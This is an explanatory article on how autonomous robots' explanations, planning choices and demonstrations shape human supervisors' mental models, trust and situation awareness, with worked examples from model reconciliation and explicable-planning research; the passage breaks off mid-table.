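# How a supervisor's understanding of a robot depends on what the robot tells them

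## What does a robot's supervisor need to understand?

The supervisor of an autonomous robot gives it a task, watches it work and can intervene, but does not steer each movement. Supervisors oversee robots that inspect offshore energy platforms, work inside nuclear plants and respond to emergencies. Because the robot chooses its own actions, the supervisor has to decide when to leave it alone, when to ask questions and when to step in. These decisions depend on the supervisor's mental model, which is what they believe about how the robot works, what its goals are and what it will do. A robot can change that mental model by giving explanations, which are information in words, pictures or demonstrations that helps a person make sense of its behaviour.

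### Supervising, steering and working alongside

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. As Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, defined it in 1992, one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop, the fast cycle of sensing and correcting that keeps a machine on course. In remote control, the person runs that loop. Someone driving a robot by joystick has to see a wall coming and turn the wheels, so a two-second radio delay makes driving dangerous. A supervisor can tolerate the same delay because the robot avoids the wall by itself, and only the next report or instruction arrives late. But unlike a driver, a supervisor may not know why the robot turned.

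People who work next to a robot may not know what it will do next. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, give the example of an assistive arm that may not reveal whether it will hand over a cup or set it down. The person has to adapt their movements to the arm's quickly and at some risk of contact, but they can at least see the arm. A remote supervisor often sees much less. Control screens typically show a remote robot as a moving dot, as Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) point out in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, and the dot doesn't show what the robot can do. Ideally, they write, the supervisor would give the robot goals, such as inspecting an area and dealing with any emergency there. In practice, the same person may have to manage several robots that all work differently,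 and usually did not design any of them.

### One detour, several causes

Suppose a supervisor sends a ground robot to photograph a valve on an offshore platform. The direct route is a 40-metre corridor, but the supervisor's screen shows the robot turning away from it and starting along a 70-metre walkway around the outside. This detour is just as ambiguous as a robot's hesitation, which Pagliarani and colleagues observe may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure.

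| Possible cause | What has happened | What the supervisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed map | The robot's sensors found scaffolding across the corridor | Leave the robot alone and expect the photograph later |
| Different priority | The corridor is open, but the robot avoids the hot pipework in it | Accept the detour or, if the photograph is urgent, change the priority |
| Fault | The robot's estimate of its own position is 15 metres off | Stop the robot |

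A wrong guess can lead to a wasted inspection if the supervisor halts the robot because of scaffolding, or to a lost robot if they wait out a position fault.

Three terms from robot planning help describe what the supervisor is missing. A plan is a sequence of actions chosen to reach a goal, such as leaving the dock, following the walkway, stopping at the valve and taking the photograph. A policy gives the robot's action in every situation, including when the walkway turns out to be closed. Both are often based on a reward function, which sets how many points the robot gains or loses from each outcome, and so what it prefers. If the robot loses 1 point per metre and 50 points for passing the pipework, it loses 40 + 50 = 90 points on the 40-metre corridor and 70 points on the 70-metre walkway, so it takes the walkway. A supervisor who thinks that only distance counts would see the longer route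 as a mistake. A supervisor who knows the numbers can also work out that the robot would take the corridor if the pipework penalty were below 30 points.

A robot's model consists of the facts, action rules, costs and goals from which it computes its behaviour. The scaffolding is a fact missing from the supervisor's mental model, and the pipework penalty is a missing cost. The position fault is a harder case because the robot's own model is wrong, and any reason the robot gives for its route may repeat the error.

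In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe two ways for a robot to respond when its behaviour doesn't match a person's mental model. It can do what the person expects, or it can change the expectation by explaining. Their method for explaining, model reconciliation, corrects the differences between the person's model and the robot's that make a plan look wrong.

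### Explanations, status displays and readable movement

Robots also communicate information that is not an explanation in this sense, such as a status display showing where the robot is, how much battery it has left and what it is doing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee in the United States, calls this "display transparency" and separates it from "explainability", which concerns the logic or reasons behind a past action. The committee thinks that people in time-pressed operations decide mainly from the real-time display, and that explanations mostly improve the mental model they bring to the next situation. When there is time to read, both can affect the decision directly. The supervisor probably has time to read a sentence about scaffolding during the detour, but would not have time if the robot were sliding toward an edge.

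Designers can also shape a robot's movement so that people can read it. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) distinguishes explainability, which concerns the reasons for a robot's behaviour, from legibility, which is a person's ability to understand its intentions by watching. Pagliarani and colleagues measure legibility by taking the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal at each moment and averaging it over the movement, with more weight on the early part.

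For instance, suppose the robot's goal is either the valve or a nearby pump, and the first half of the approach counts twice as much as the second. On a direct approach, the observer gives the valve a probability of 0.5 in the first half and 0.9 in the second, for a score of (2 × 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.63. If the robot swings wide toward the valve's side early on, the first probability might rise to 0.8 and the score to 0.83. But an exaggerated curve can make the path less predictable even as it makes the goal obvious. The same framework scores predictability separately, as the average log-probability per step that an observer who already knows the goal would give to the path taken.

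Neither score helps much in explaining the detour. The supervisor set the goal and so already knows it, and even a very legible approach to the valve doesn't show whether the robot is avoiding scaffolding or hot pipes. Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to make themselves intelligible mainly through movement, with other signals in support. That is sensible advice for a robot that shares a room with people, but less useful when the supervisor sees the robot only as a dot on a screen.

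### Situation awareness

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is going on at a given moment. In the widely used account by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, it has three levels:

- **Perception** is noticing the relevant elements. The supervisor sees that the robot has left the corridor.
- **Comprehension** is grasping what they mean. The supervisor understands that scaffolding blocks the way.
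- **Projection** is anticipating what comes next. The supervisor foresees a late photograph and a robot that must recharge before its next task.

A supervisor's mental model of the robot lasts longer than their awareness of any one situation. They bring it to each new situation and use it to interpret the dot on the screen and predict what will happen next. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) distinguishes awareness from decision-making and notes that operators can make poor decisions even when their awareness is excellent.

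In principle, an explanation can serve every level of situation awareness by covering what the robot did, why, and what it will do next or would do if conditions changed. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) uses these levels to work out what information a person needs and then to check whether explanations supply it.

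*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that suggests the levels depend on different information. Forty-eight people each watched three episodes, about ten minutes long, of a simulated robot collecting materials for a house in the video game Minecraft. In one episode they got no explanation. In another they got a short phrase stating the current output of the robot's policy. In the remaining one they saw the policy itself, drawn as a decision tree (a branching diagram of conditions and actions) with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted the episode and asked multiple-choice questions, three for each level.

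Explanations made no significant difference to perception, probably because everyone could already see the game from the robot's viewpoint. Both the phrase and the tree improved comprehension. Only the tree improved projection, which the researchers tested by asking for the robot's next action, its action under changed conditions, and the conditions that would produce a desired action. This makes sense because the tree showed the robot's policy, which specifies what the robot does when circumstances change, while a phrase about the current action contains little of that information. But each tree had only two layers of conditions and four possible outcomes. An inspection robot's policy would be far larger, and it is unclear how much of it a supervisor could absorb from a diagram.

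### Measuring a mental model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people do and say. They first have to choose which part of the model to study. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues use a common division between functional models (what the robot does) and structural models (how it works). A supervisor can have a good functional model and a poor structural one, or the reverse, just as many competent drivers could not describe a gearbox.

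Researchers commonly measure understanding in three ways. The most direct is to show people new cases and ask them to predict what the robot will do. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a quick way to learn about a person's mental model, provided that the researcher has a clear rationale for choosing the cases. The choice matters because people can be right for the wrong reason. A supervisor who thinks that the inspection robot prefers outdoor routes will correctly predict that it takes the walkway whenever the corridor has scaffolding in it. The error shows only in a case where the mistaken belief and the correct one lead to different predictions, such as a clear corridor with cold pipes. For this reason, the paper recommends that people also rate their confidence and explain each prediction.

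Researchers get richer material by asking people to describe the robot, draw a diagram of it or answer questions about it. They can score a description by breaking it into concepts and relations and counting how many also appear in an expert's version. For example, Hoffman and colleagues divide an expert's account of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. This work is slow, interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and people often cannot put everything they know into words. Explaining a system to someone else also improves a person's own understanding of it, so these methods can change the understanding that researchers are trying to measure.

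The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people how far they agree that they understand the robot, or that they know what it is doing and why. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues did this in a 2018 study of MIRIAM, a conversational assistant that answers questions about remote vehicles. Participants rated their understanding before and after the assistant explained events, and the explanations improved the ratings marginally. These ratings measure subjective understanding, which is how well people say they understand. This can be quite different from objective understanding, which is how accurately they predict or describe the robot's behaviour when tested, and people often overestimate their grasp of complex systems.

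Even the objective tests can disagree. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. They also cite 1980s work in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore advise using more than one method.

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems and found that the type of system and the habits of each research community influenced the choice of method more than theory did. Two studies that both report "better mental models" may therefore have measured different things. Systems that adapt make this problem worse, according to Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal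 for a research workshop. If a software update changes how the inspection robot chooses its routes, a supervisor's answers that were accurate last month become wrong, even though the supervisor's understanding hasn't changed.

### Understanding and trust

Understanding is what a person knows about a robot, and trust is their willingness to rely on it. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot and depends on the setting. Each of the three can change without the others. A supervisor may trust a robot because it has never failed, even if they do not understand it, or may trust it less after learning how its position sensor works.

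A supervisor needs calibrated trust, which is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not, so less trust is sometimes better. Suppose the inspection robot completes 98 of 100 trips through dry corridors and 60 of 100 over wet grating, and its supervisor expects about 90 successes in 100 everywhere. That supervisor watches the corridors too closely and the grating not closely enough. A reassuring explanation that raises the expectation to 95 makes it more accurate for the corridors but less accurate for the grating, where the error is more dangerous. Hoffman and colleagues similarly write that people always hold some mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, which varies with the task. A single trust score taken at the end of an experiment averages over these differences, and the researchers recommend measuring trust repeatedly instead.

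Explanations can raise trust without adding understanding. The National Academies report cites studies in which explanations with no meaningful new information still led people to rely too much on a system. It explains this with a 2004 model by the researchers John Lee and Katrina See, in which trust grows in several ways. People trust what makes them feel safe. They also trust what sounds familiar, so they can come to trust a machine that talks like a pilot as they would a pilot, whatever it says. They may also follow the machine's reasoning and judge it. Only this last way depends on understanding, and it takes the most time.

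In a second experiment by Paleja and colleagues, people rated a robot more highly when it explained itself with a decision tree, but the tree did not help them finish faster. Thirty people built the Minecraft house together with the robot, so they were teammates more than supervisors. The robot ran the same program throughout and only the explanations differed, so the higher ratings cannot reflect a more capable robot. Participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. They also trusted it more, at least among those who were shown only how the robot chose its own actions, and not its guesses about what they were doing. Yet the more skilled players took longer to finish with explanations than without. Less skilled players finished faster with the short phrase and gained nothing from the tree. The researchers divided the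 players by skill only after seeing their building times, into groups of 17 and 13, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the ratings.

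## Why does a good explanation depend on what the listener already believes?

An explanation changes the listener's mental model, so its effect depends on what that model already contains. For example, the inspection robot takes a detour along the walkway to avoid the penalty for passing hot pipework in the corridor. Ana, one of its supervisors, doesn't know about the penalty and thinks the robot is wasting time. Ben knows about the penalty but wrongly believes the walkway is closed for repairs, so the route looks impossible to him. A message about the pipework would fully explain the detour to Ana but wouldn't help Ben, who needs to hear that the walkway is open. A calibrated explanation fits what a particular listener already knows and wrongly believes, so it would be different for Ana and Ben even though the robot's reasons are the same.

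Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a formal theory in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Earlier planning software had mostly justified a plan by showing that it was correct given the software's own model, meaning its facts, actions and goals. The researchers call this kind of explanation a "soliloquy". It can help an engineer who is debugging the robot and knows its model well. But most supervisors have a different model in mind, so an argument that starts from the robot's model may not answer their question. The researchers note that doctors already adjust for such differences by giving patients and colleagues different amounts of detail.

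### Correcting the listener's model

The theory compares the robot's model, R, with the robot's estimate of the person's mental model, H. Both are written in the same format. As Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) point out in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, people's mental models aren't written in planning code, so H only stands in for what the person expects the robot to do.

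C(π, R) is the cost of a plan π in the robot's model, which is the sum of the costs of its actions. If the plan would fail in a model, its cost there is infinite. C*(R) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal. The plan is optimal for the robot when

C(π, R) = C*(R).

It looks wrong to the person when C(π, H) is greater than C*(H), because the person can then think of a better plan. An explanation E is a set of corrections to H. It is complete when

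C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E).

Each correction must bring the person's model closer to R, the robot's own model, by adding something that R contains or removing something that R lacks. The robot looks for corrections after which the person, like the robot, could not think of a better plan. The 2017 paper also accepts partial explanations, which make the plan look less bad without making it look best.

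The table applies this to the detour, with the same penalties as before. Carla, another supervisor, makes both Ana's mistake and Ben's.

| Model | Points lost in the corridor | Points lost on the walkway | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's | 90 | 70 | Walkway |
| Ana's | 40 | 70 | Corridor |
| Ben's | 90 | Impossible | Corridor |
| Carla's | 40 | Impossible | Corridor |
| Carla's, after hearing that the walkway is open | 40 | 70 | Corridor |
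| Carla's, after also hearing about the pipework | 90 | 70 | Walkway |

Once Carla knows the walkway is open, the robot's route seems possible to her but still a bad choice. More generally, Chakraborti and colleagues argue that showing a plan would work is necessary but may not be enough to explain why the robot chose it.

People who ask for an explanation often have a foil in mind, the alternative behaviour they expected. If Carla asks "Why that route?", a complete explanation has to show that the robot's plan is at least as good as every alternative she could think of. If she asks "Why not the corridor?", the robot only has to show that its plan is better than taking the corridor, which may take fewer corrections. Carla might then name another foil, so the explanation may take several exchanges.

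As Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge, the definition doesn't require the robot's model to be true. With the position fault, model reconciliation could therefore replace a supervisor's correct belief with the robot's mistake. The rule that corrections must agree with R does prevent the robot from deliberately telling falsehoods when they are convenient.

Researchers still define model reconciliation this way, for example in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of work on robots.

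### The robot that has to tuck its arm

The main example in the 2017 paper is Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it could topple over. This is not obvious to someone new to the robot, so their mental model might differ from the robot's model.

| Action | Robot's model | Person's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Has neither requirement |
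| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Tucks the arm only |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

Suppose Fetch has to carry a block from one place to another. Its plan has four actions: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block. Tucking looks pointless to the person. If the best plan is the one with the fewest actions, the robot's plan is not the best in the person's model, because that model also allows a three-action plan that skips the tuck.

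The two models differ in three ways, so the robot could give any of 2³ = 8 combinations of corrections, from none to all three. The table shows each combination.

| What the person learns | Cheapest plan in the corrected model | Does the robot's plan look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down (3) | No, tucking looks pointless |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Yes |
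| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down (4) | No, the torso seems to stay up |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down (3) | No, tucking looks pointless |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down (5) | No, crouching seems to be missing |
| Moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Yes |
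| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down (4) | Yes, tied with crouching |
| All three | Pick up, tuck, move, put down (4) | Yes |

The robot only needs to make one correction, which is that its arm must be tucked for it to move. The person still doesn't know that the torso has to be down, or that tucking the arm lowers it, but neither gap makes this plan look wrong.

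This explanation can stop working when the person learns another true fact about the robot, though. Suppose they later read in the manual that the robot must also lower its torso before moving. They still don't know that tucking lowers the torso, so the plan that made sense before now seems to skip a step.

### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation, which differ in how much the robot tells the person and in what it can guarantee.

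| Explanation | Technical name | Corrections for Fetch | Always makes the plan look best? | Can later corrections undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All differences between the models | Model patch explanation | 3 | Yes | No |
| Differences in the plan's own actions | Plan patch explanation | 3 | No | Yes |
| Smallest complete set | Minimally complete explanation | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest set that later corrections cannot undo | Minimally monotonic explanation | 2 | Yes | No |

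A robot can easily list the differences that concern the actions in its plan, but the list can include irrelevant details and omit the one that matters. Ana's mistake is about the corridor, but the robot's plan uses only the walkway, so the list would leave out the hot pipework. With Fetch, limiting the list to the plan's actions doesn't shorten the explanation, because all three differences concern tucking and moving, and the plan includes both.

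For a lasting explanation of the Fetch plan, the robot has to say that tucking lowers the torso and state one of the two requirements for moving. The 2017 paper's version uses the lowered-torso requirement, so it leaves out the tucked-arm correction, which was enough by itself. The person would then think that crouching works just as well as tucking, and might reasonably ask why the robot tucked. The definition counts this tie as a success, but if the person names crouching as a foil, the stricter condition in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* applies, and the robot's plan must have a lower cost than the crouching plan.

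The definitions also treat every correction as equally useful, but people may find some more useful than others. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types* (2019), a brief report, found that people prefer explanations about the effects of actions. They might therefore find "tucking also lowers the torso" more helpful than "moving requires a lowered torso", although each counts as one correction. Designers could weight the corrections differently without changing the method. The theory doesn't cover the order in which the robot gives them, because it treats an explanation as an unordered set.

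Chakraborti and colleagues tested how much shorter the explanations could get by running their software on four problems from each of three standard planning tests. They created the person's model by deleting random requirements and effects from the robot's model.

| Planning test | All differences | Differences in the plan's actions | Smallest lasting set | Smallest complete set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
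| Stacking blocks | 10 | 4–8 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Operating a planetary rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Delivering packages | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

In the block and rover problems, a person would hear at most five corrections instead of ten. In the package problems, the number barely fell because nearly every difference affected the plan. The study counted corrections and involved no people, so it provides little evidence about how easy the explanations are to understand.

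### Searching through possible models

To find the smallest complete explanation, the software starts with the person's current model and checks every version one correction away, then every version two corrections away, and so on. It stops at the first version in which the robot's plan is optimal. With Fetch, that version is one correction away. To save time, the software first tries corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the plan the person would currently expect.

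To find the smallest lasting explanation, the software starts from the robot's model and looks for corrections it can safely leave out. With Fetch, it can leave out either of the two requirements for moving, and the plan still looks best. It can't leave out both, because then there would be no reason to tuck. It also can't leave out the fact that tucking lowers the torso, because then the plan would seem to fail. The smallest lasting explanation therefore has two of the three corrections.

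Once the software finds that leaving out a certain fact spoils the explanation, it can skip every larger set of omissions that includes that fact. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, this reduced the number of models it had to examine from 1,024 (2¹⁰) to between 32 and 128.

The search is still slow because every check requires solving a planning problem. For one block-stacking problem, finding the smallest complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 seconds with five, 600 seconds with seven and 6,850 seconds (nearly two hours) with ten. Computers have become faster since 2017, but the time grows so steeply that the search would still become slow as the number of differences increased.

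A quicker version replaces the full check with three simpler tests. The plan has to work in the corrected model, each action has to achieve something that a later action or the goal needs, and the corrections have to either make the plan more efficient or make the person's expected plan fail. In two package problems, this cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36. But the resulting explanations had only three of the five corrections needed for a complete explanation, so a person could still have thought of a better plan.

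### Behaving as expected

A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by choosing an explicable plan, one that already makes sense under the person's mental model. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) look for the plan with the lowest sum of its cost and its distance from the plan the person expects.

There are several ways to measure that distance. One is to compare the sets of actions in the two plans:

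distance = 1 − (actions in both plans) / (actions in either plan).

Comparing only the kinds of action in two plans isn't enough. Suppose a driver expects a self-driving car to signal before it changes lanes, but it signals afterward. Both plans contain the same two kinds of action, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/2 = 0. The researchers therefore also compare the situations the car passes through and how each action prepares for the next. They asked 20 licensed drivers to mark each action in a set of simulated plans as explicable or not, then trained software to predict the resulting scores from the distances.

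The software then planned for 13 new driving problems, and ten people scored the results. They scored the explicable plan higher than the most efficient plan in every problem, although the explicable plan was less efficient in seven of them. The researchers repeated the test with a Fetch robot that delivered drinks and electronic devices. The most efficient plan was to carry both on one tray, while the explicable plan was to make separate trips. Nine people gave the explicable plans higher scores in this test too.

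In that example, the expected behaviour may also be the better one, because a drink could spill on the device and the robot's model gave this risk less weight than the person's did. When a plan looks wrong to an observer, the robot's model may be missing something.

Explicable plans are most useful when the supervisor is too busy to read explanations or the robot has a poor connection. But they can require a lot of extra effort from the robot, and sometimes the robot cannot do what the supervisor expects. If scaffolding blocks the corridor, for example, the robot cannot take Ana's preferred route. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) therefore treats explanations and expected behaviour as complementary ways to reduce the gap between the robot's model and the supervisor's expectations.

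A robot can also do some of each. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have it choose the plan and explanation that minimise

(number of corrections) + α × (extra cost of the plan).

The extra cost is the difference between the plan's cost and the cost of the robot's lowest-cost plan. The plan the robot picks must look best to the person after the corrections. The designer chooses α, which sets how many corrections the robot would give to avoid one unit of extra cost. At α = 0, the robot picks the plan that needs the fewest corrections. When α is high enough, it picks its lowest-cost plan and gives as many corrections as that plan needs.

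In one example, a robot has to take a photograph inside a damaged building while its supervisor follows along on an old map. The robot can clear some rubble and tell the supervisor only that the expected path is blocked. Or it can take its most efficient route, through a collapsed wall, and tell the supervisor about three changes, the blocked path and two passages that have opened up.

The same researchers calculated averages for a set of similar maps, which they used in an experiment. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2018) reports these averages again.

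| Plan | Average plan cost | Average number of corrections | Score in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 | 1 + 3α |
| Explicable | 16 | 0 | 10.5α |

If these averages described a single problem, the robot would choose the explicable plan when α is below about 0.13, the lowest-cost plan when α is above 0.5, and a compromise in between. At α = 0.5, it would accept up to two units of extra cost to save one correction.

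The compromise is attractive here because it removes more than half of the corrections for less than a third of the explicable plan's extra cost. However, the averages come from 124, 25 and 40 cases respectively, and not every map offered every kind of plan, so the maps may explain part of the difference. The formula also counts a correction the same whether the supervisor takes a second or a minute to understand it.

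### The search-and-rescue experiments

In the 2018 study, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues ran two experiments to compare the theory with what people do. In both, a simulated robot was inside a damaged building, and a supervisor outside had an outdated map.

In the first experiment, participants took the robot's place. They saw the true map with a plan drawn on it, next to their teammate's map. They had to mark changes on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the plan would work and was the best available. Each participant explained 12 plans. Twelve people received only these instructions, and another ten were also told to use as little information as they could. The researchers sorted the explanations into the types from the theory.

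People who had no reason to be brief mostly listed all the differences between the maps. The researchers suggest they did so because there were few to list. When people were asked to be brief, most explanations included only the fewest differences needed to explain the plan fully, as Sreedharan and colleagues report in their book. People can evidently work out which differences matter to a plan and leave out the rest.

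It is less clear whether participants would explain a plan this way without prompting, because they had all been shown how to mark changes on a map. The researchers chose this method because the theory starts from differences between models. Participants could add other kinds of explanation, and some did. The researchers also excluded five people who had misunderstood the instructions.

In the second experiment, 27 participants acted as the supervisor and judged the robot's plans on 12 maps each. They had to decide whether each plan was the best one or just one that worked, and could ask for an explanation first. On six of the maps, the robot used its optimal plan and gave people who asked a randomly chosen type of explanation. On the other six, it could use an explicable plan with no explanation, or a compromise with a short explanation.

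Most participants judged the plans correctly with the help of the explanations and found them useful and easy to understand. They asked for an explanation about as often for the compromise as for the robot's optimal plan, since both looked wrong on their old map. The compromise made explanations shorter but did not make people ask for them less. As the theory predicts, people asked much less often about explicable plans, which were already optimal on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time.

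Chakraborti and colleagues think this happened partly because the scoring rewarded caution. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation took away 5. If a participant has probability p of being right without an explanation, they can expect 50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20 points by not asking. If an explanation would make them certain of the right answer, they get 45 by asking. Asking is then better whenever p is below about 0.93, so even a fairly confident participant should ask. The researchers also warned of a 400-point penalty for approving a plan that could not work, although none of the plans had this fault. Participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other.

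The other part of the researchers' explanation is that people are not perfect planners. The theory assumes that a person finds the best plan in their mental model as reliably as the robot's software would, but someone can have an accurate map and still not see which route is shortest. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption by letting the explained plan be slightly worse than the best one in the person's model. This allows for small errors in comparing plans, but doesn't help someone who cannot compare them at all. For that person, the robot could simplify the problem or show a specific alternative and the time or effort it would take. Sreedharan and colleagues say in their book that researchers are still far from an accurate model of how people reason about plans.

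The experiments also gave the robot unusually good information about its listener. The researchers had made both maps, so the software had an exact record of how they differed. This is somewhat realistic, because rescue teams often start from a shared blueprint. But a supervisor may misremember the blueprint or have wrong beliefs about the robot's abilities, and the experiments tested only differences in a map. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also notes that the 2017 method assumes a known user model, although other researchers have since developed ways to estimate one. The samples were small, and the participants were mostly students. They had no rescue to coordinate while they studied the maps, so the results may not carry over to professional supervisors under time pressure.

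### When the person corrects the robot

In the original theory, only the person's model changes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) allows either model to be corrected. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm that helps people with severe motor impairments do everyday tasks. The user guides the arm with a joystick while the robot helps complete each action. Users therefore have more direct control than a supervisor, but may be just as puzzled when the robot doesn't offer to do something.

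If the user asks why the robot cannot grasp the "greenish cup", a large language model (software that can interpret ordinary wording) matches this phrase to the green mug in the robot's database. The system then checks the robot's records for one of five explanations.

| What the system finds | What it tells the user |
|---|---|
| The object is not in the robot's database | The robot doesn't know this kind of object |
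| The action is available now | The robot can do it after all |
| The robot knows the object but has not located it in the scene | The robot cannot see it |
| Something is preventing the action | The missing condition, such as having to grasp a flask before pouring from it |
| The action is neither available nor on the list of blocked actions | The robot has no training in this action |

In this example, the robot has information about green mugs but has not located one in the scene. The system can infer the user's relevant belief from the question, without a full copy of the user's mental model. Someone who asks why the robot cannot grasp a cup presumably thinks the robot can see the cup. But the system learns about a wrong belief only if the user asks about it.

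The user can also reject the explanation. If the robot reports that a microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the system changes the robot's model. If the robot has not located an object, the system uses a vision model to search the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the user can guide the arm towards the object so that the system can record the object's position. Users cannot teach the robot new skills or new kinds of object this way, because that usually takes an expert.

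Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 example situations, three times each. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had not located an object and 79% of those in which a condition was missing. Its suggested fixes were right 78% of the time. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's database. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for a bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the score for missing conditions to 92%. A model that had the camera picture but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tests, so the explanations depended on the records.

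These scores average the judgements of one of the researchers and the language model that produced the answers. The two agreed closely, but neither was independent. The researchers operated the real robot themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether the explanations improve users' mental models.

Two-way correction could help with the inspection robot's position fault, where the supervisor may be right and the robot wrong. But it can also add a person's mistakes to the robot's model. If the user says that the microwave is open when it is closed, the system accepts the statement, and the robot will plan as though the door were open.

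## How do people work out a robot's priorities from watching it?

With model reconciliation, a robot tells a person which facts or costs they have wrong. A robot can also perform a few well-chosen tasks so that the person can work out its priorities. Researchers call each performance a demonstration. For example, if the inspection robot avoids the corridor when the pipes are hot and uses it when they are cold, a supervisor watching it can conclude, without being told, that heat affects the route. Demonstrations are meant to help the person predict what the robot will do in situations they have never seen, because no set of examples can cover everything a robot will meet.

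### Reasoning backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from observed behaviour. Engineers have used it to let robots learn what people want. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, swapped the roles, so that the robot demonstrates and the person works out which priorities would make its behaviour the best choice.

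*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses the example of a robot that delivers a package across a grid. The robot loses 1 point for every action and 3 points for every patch of mud it crosses, and gains 3.5 points for recharging. The person watching knows that these things affect the robot's score but doesn't know how many points each is worth.

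In one demonstration, the robot takes two extra steps to go around some mud. Suppose the direct route takes 6 actions and the detour takes 8. If mud costs m points, the direct route costs 6 + m and the detour costs 8. A robot that picks the cheapest route would take the detour only if

8 ≤ 6 + m, which means m ≥ 2.

The person can now rule out every reward function in which mud costs less than two actions. The general form of this constraint is

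w · (μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0.

Here w is the list of weights in the reward function, and each μ counts how often a route involves mud, recharging and actions. If outcomes are uncertain, μ holds the expected counts, and a robot that values early rewards more gives later events less weight. For the detour, μ_robot is (0, 0, 8) and μ_alternative is (1, 0, 6). The difference is (−1, 0, 2), so the constraint becomes

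−w_mud + 2 × w_action ≥ 0.

With w_action at −1, w_mud must be −2 or lower, as before. Every possible reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. The constraint limits the possible reward functions to one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. Each further demonstration can add another boundary and leave a smaller region.

Behaviour alone never determines the weights completely, because only their ratios affect what the robot does. A robot with weights of −6, 7 and −2 would act exactly like this one. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2021) also points out that a reward function of all zeros satisfies every such constraint, since all behaviour then earns the same reward. Lee and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing the overall size of the weights. Setting the penalty for an action to 1 has the same effect and makes the arithmetic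 easier.

### When a demonstration is informative

The detour shows that mud costs at least 2, but it could still cost 3 or 300. To set an upper limit, the robot has to show a detour that it refuses to take. Lee and colleagues use a second map with two patches of mud, where avoiding mud altogether takes four extra steps. The robot drives through instead. (It must cross only one patch, since crossing both would cost 6 points and the detour would be cheaper.) If the direct route again takes 6 actions, then

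6 + m ≤ 10, which means m ≤ 4.

Together, the demonstrations show that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4 points. But how much a person learns from each one depends on what they expected to see.

| What the person thinks mud costs | Route they expect when the detour takes 2 extra steps | Route they expect when it takes 4 extra steps | Demonstration that would surprise them |
|---|---|---|---|
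| 1 | Through the mud | Through the mud | The two-step detour |
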